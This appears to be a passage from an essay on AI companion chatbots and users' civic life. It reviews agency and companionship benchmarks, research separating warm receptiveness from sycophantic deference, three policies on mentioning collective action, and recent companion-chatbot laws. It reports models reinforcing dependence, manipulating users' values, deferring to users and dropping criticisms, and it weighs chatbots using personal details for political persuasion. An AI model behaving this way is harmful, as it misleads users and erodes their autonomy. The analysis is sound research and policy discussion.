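Outsiders can check developers' promises with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test messages with a method for scoring the replies. A developer could also use a benchmark as a training objective by adding its score to the reward.

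*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures whether a model asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating users' values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. AI models write the test messages and grade the replies. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for user agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an overall score alone would have hidden the result most relevant to autonomy. More capable models did not consistently do better.

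*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond to people who treat them as companions. It uses 368 prompts based on psychological theory and users' own accounts, and classes each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models tested: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models behave.

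*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's measures to conversations in which a simulated user gradually confides in a chatbot. It focused on sycophancy, claims to be humanlike, encouraging isolation and trying to retain the user. The original test used one AI judge, while this one used three and took the majority view. All three disagreed in only about 1.6 per cent of judgments. This agreement suggests the judgments are consistent, though the judges could all share the same mistake.

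Testing whole conversations is an improvement, because a reply that is harmless once may do harm on the thirtieth evening. But the tenant's chatbot could do well on both benchmarks, since it didn't pretend to be human, beg her to stay or discourage her from seeing friends. Neither benchmark measures whether a model mentions other people who might share a user's problem, or what users go on to do. Training hard on these scores might produce a chatbot that regularly reminds users it is an AI but still takes up all their evenings.

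### Warmth without agreement

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would be a mistake for developers to reduce sycophancy by training warmth out of their models. The paper distinguishes deference, where a model changes its judgment to suit the user, from receptiveness, where it shows that it has understood the user's view and may still disagree. For example, "I can see why you like the poem, but I think it has serious flaws" is receptive without being deferential.

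Common tests of sycophancy confuse receptiveness with sycophancy. Isley and colleagues took posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked an AI model to rewrite the top comments more receptively while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 98 per cent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as considerably more sycophantic. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen. This was true even of participants who thought that person was in the wrong.

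To measure deference by itself, the researchers gave a model each conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of somebody else's behaviour. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Syc}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\big(\pi(s_{\text{user}}),\,\pi(s_{\text{neutral}})\big)\big]$$

where $R$ is 1 if the neutral version draws more blame than the user's version, 0 if it draws less, and ½ if the blame is the same. A score of 0.5 means that the model doesn't favour users over strangers. They then tried two ways of making models more receptive.

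| Model | Deference at the start | After an instruction to be more receptive | After judging first and rewriting the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Simply telling the models to be receptive made them more deferential. When they first reached a judgment and then rephrased it, they became much more receptive and their judgments hardly changed. A developer could use the same order in training, rewarding the substance of a reply before its tone.

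The starting scores look better than the finding by Li, Menon and colleagues would suggest, which was that models leave out many of their criticisms when the user is at fault. Both results can hold, since a model may give the same verdict with fewer reasons. Isley and colleagues tested only conflicts between individuals, and they asked people which reply they preferred but did not track what those people did afterward.

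For an angry tenant, receptiveness is the part of a companion worth keeping. The companion can tell her that her anger makes sense and also that a letter from one tenant is easy to ignore. A sycophancy test that penalises a companion for saying her anger makes sense would push developers to make chatbots colder without making them more useful.

### Should a chatbot encourage people to organise?

None of these objectives specifies what a chatbot should say about collective action. A company whose chatbot urges millions of people to vote or organise exercises political influence. But a chatbot that never mentions collective remedies favours private ones, because it still drafts individual letters and recommends therapists.

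One policy is for the companion to say nothing about collective action unless the user asks. A user who complains about her landlord, for example, hasn't asked about organizing with other tenants, so the companion wouldn't raise it. This lets the user decide what to discuss and keeps the company out of politics. It also fits OpenAI's view that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to act on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

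But the policy is less neutral than it sounds, because the tenant didn't ask for a letter to the landlord either, and the chatbot offered one. When Monrad asked ChatGPT about anger at work, it suggested the human resources department and didn't mention unions. Enríquez and colleagues argue that a technology violates citizens' agency if it limits what they can do without their knowledge. A chatbot that volunteers every remedy except collective action comes close to that, even if nobody designed it to.

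A second policy is for the chatbot to list collective options alongside individual ones whenever they are relevant. It would tell the tenant that she can write to the landlord, get legal advice, or ask whether her neighbours received the same letter and contact a tenants' association. A good housing adviser would mention the same options, and nobody would consider it political agitation. OpenAI already does something similar for voting. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a partnership with Democracy Works to show Americans how to register and where to vote, and an effort to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral.

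Somebody still has to decide which options are relevant and which comes first. A fair policy has to apply to everyone with a grievance. The landlord who asks about unpaid rent should hear about the landlords' association, and a man who is angry about a planned hostel for asylum seekers should hear about the residents' group that opposes it. People who like the policy in the tenant's case may like it less in the case of the hostel.

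Training a model on a fixed rule could also have unintended effects. Askell and colleagues warn that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when it does no good, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A model taught always to mention a local group could learn the same thing, and users would soon ignore the suggestion.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, suggest a different way to present alternatives, in which a chatbot shows replies from several personas side by side instead of giving one finished answer. The tenant might see replies from a housing lawyer, a cautious friend and a tenants' organiser, and have to compare them, though the company would still choose the personas. The proposal draws mostly on research in neighbouring fields, including game design, and Ghosh and colleagues call for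 studies with real users.

Listing options may not increase participation much. In Hackenburg's experiments, giving people information was the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. A weak effect would be a drawback for anyone hoping to offset lost participation, but it would make the policy easier to defend because it leaves most of the decision to the user.

The third policy is active encouragement, in which the chatbot suggests that she knock on a door, asks which evening suits her and later asks how it went. In the same experiments, this kind of planning worked better than information. If companions keep people from their neighbours, a company that encourages some of them to go back is repairing damage its own product did. Friends often encourage each other in this way. Many people who stay at home would like to be more active but never get round to it, so a push may serve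 their own wishes.

A company that trains its chatbot to encourage voting influences all its users at once, whereas a friend influences one person. If a chatbot with 100 million voting-age users urged them all to vote and raised their turnout by one percentage point, it would add a million votes. If its users leaned 55 to 45 towards one party, that party would gain a net 100,000 votes, even though the message never mentioned a party. The company would also have to decide whether to encourage political involvement equally over a rent rise, a vaccine mandate and a new mosque. Governments would take an interest whatever it decided, and a chatbot that can persuade people to attend meetings can also discourage them from going.

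The personal information a companion has about its users makes this worse. To persuade the tenant, it could easily use her quarrel with her sister or the fact that she hates to feel like a coward. OpenAI forbids its models to help tailor political persuasion to a particular person, even when that person asks for it. In one of its examples, a father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, and the approved reply offers only general arguments. Using personal information about the tenant to get her to a meeting would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

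Listing options is the best of the three defaults under the definition of autonomy used here. Few people would object to learning that a chatbot had told them about an option, but many would object if they learned it had spent weeks trying to make them better citizens. Silence would not respect the tenant's autonomy, because she would probably have wanted to know about her option.

Encouragement becomes acceptable once the user has chosen a goal. If the tenant says she wants to fight the rent rise with her neighbours, the chatbot can ask which evening she is free, and it can remind a user to vote if asked. It should still leave any action to the user. OpenAI sets the same limit in its guidance on trouble with a colleague, which lets the assistant suggest ways to approach the colleague but never send a message on its own initiative. The chatbot should also accept a refusal, from the exhausted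 climate organiser as much as from the electrician.

The company still has influence under this default, since someone has to write the list, but that influence is easier to check. The company can publish its rule, and outsiders can send the chatbot matched complaints from tenants and landlords, or from supporters and opponents of a hostel, and count how often it tells each side about a group to join.

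### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI companions, mostly because of suicides and risks to children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to make clear that a companion chatbot is not human if users might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Legislators dropped a provision from an early version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a person.

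In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would bar companies from designing products to replace social interaction or induce dependence. Companies would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct people who tried to leave, which would rule out manipulative replies when a user says goodbye.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. The following month, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which as first written would have banned AI companions for minors and required chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

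These measures deal with self-harm, minors, disclosure and, in China's case, dependence, but none addresses effects on voting, organising or other civic activity. Disclosure is unlikely to help the tenant, who has always known she is talking to software. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be entirely open about how it works and still do harm.

The Chinese draft comes closest to the second premise, because it treats replacing human company as a harm in itself. But it also forbids content that endangers national security or spreads rumours that disturb public order, and a regulator with those concerns is unlikely to want chatbots helping angry tenants find each other. A law on civic effects in any country would face a version of this problem, because people would often be organising against the same government that decided when chatbots may encourage them to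 organise.
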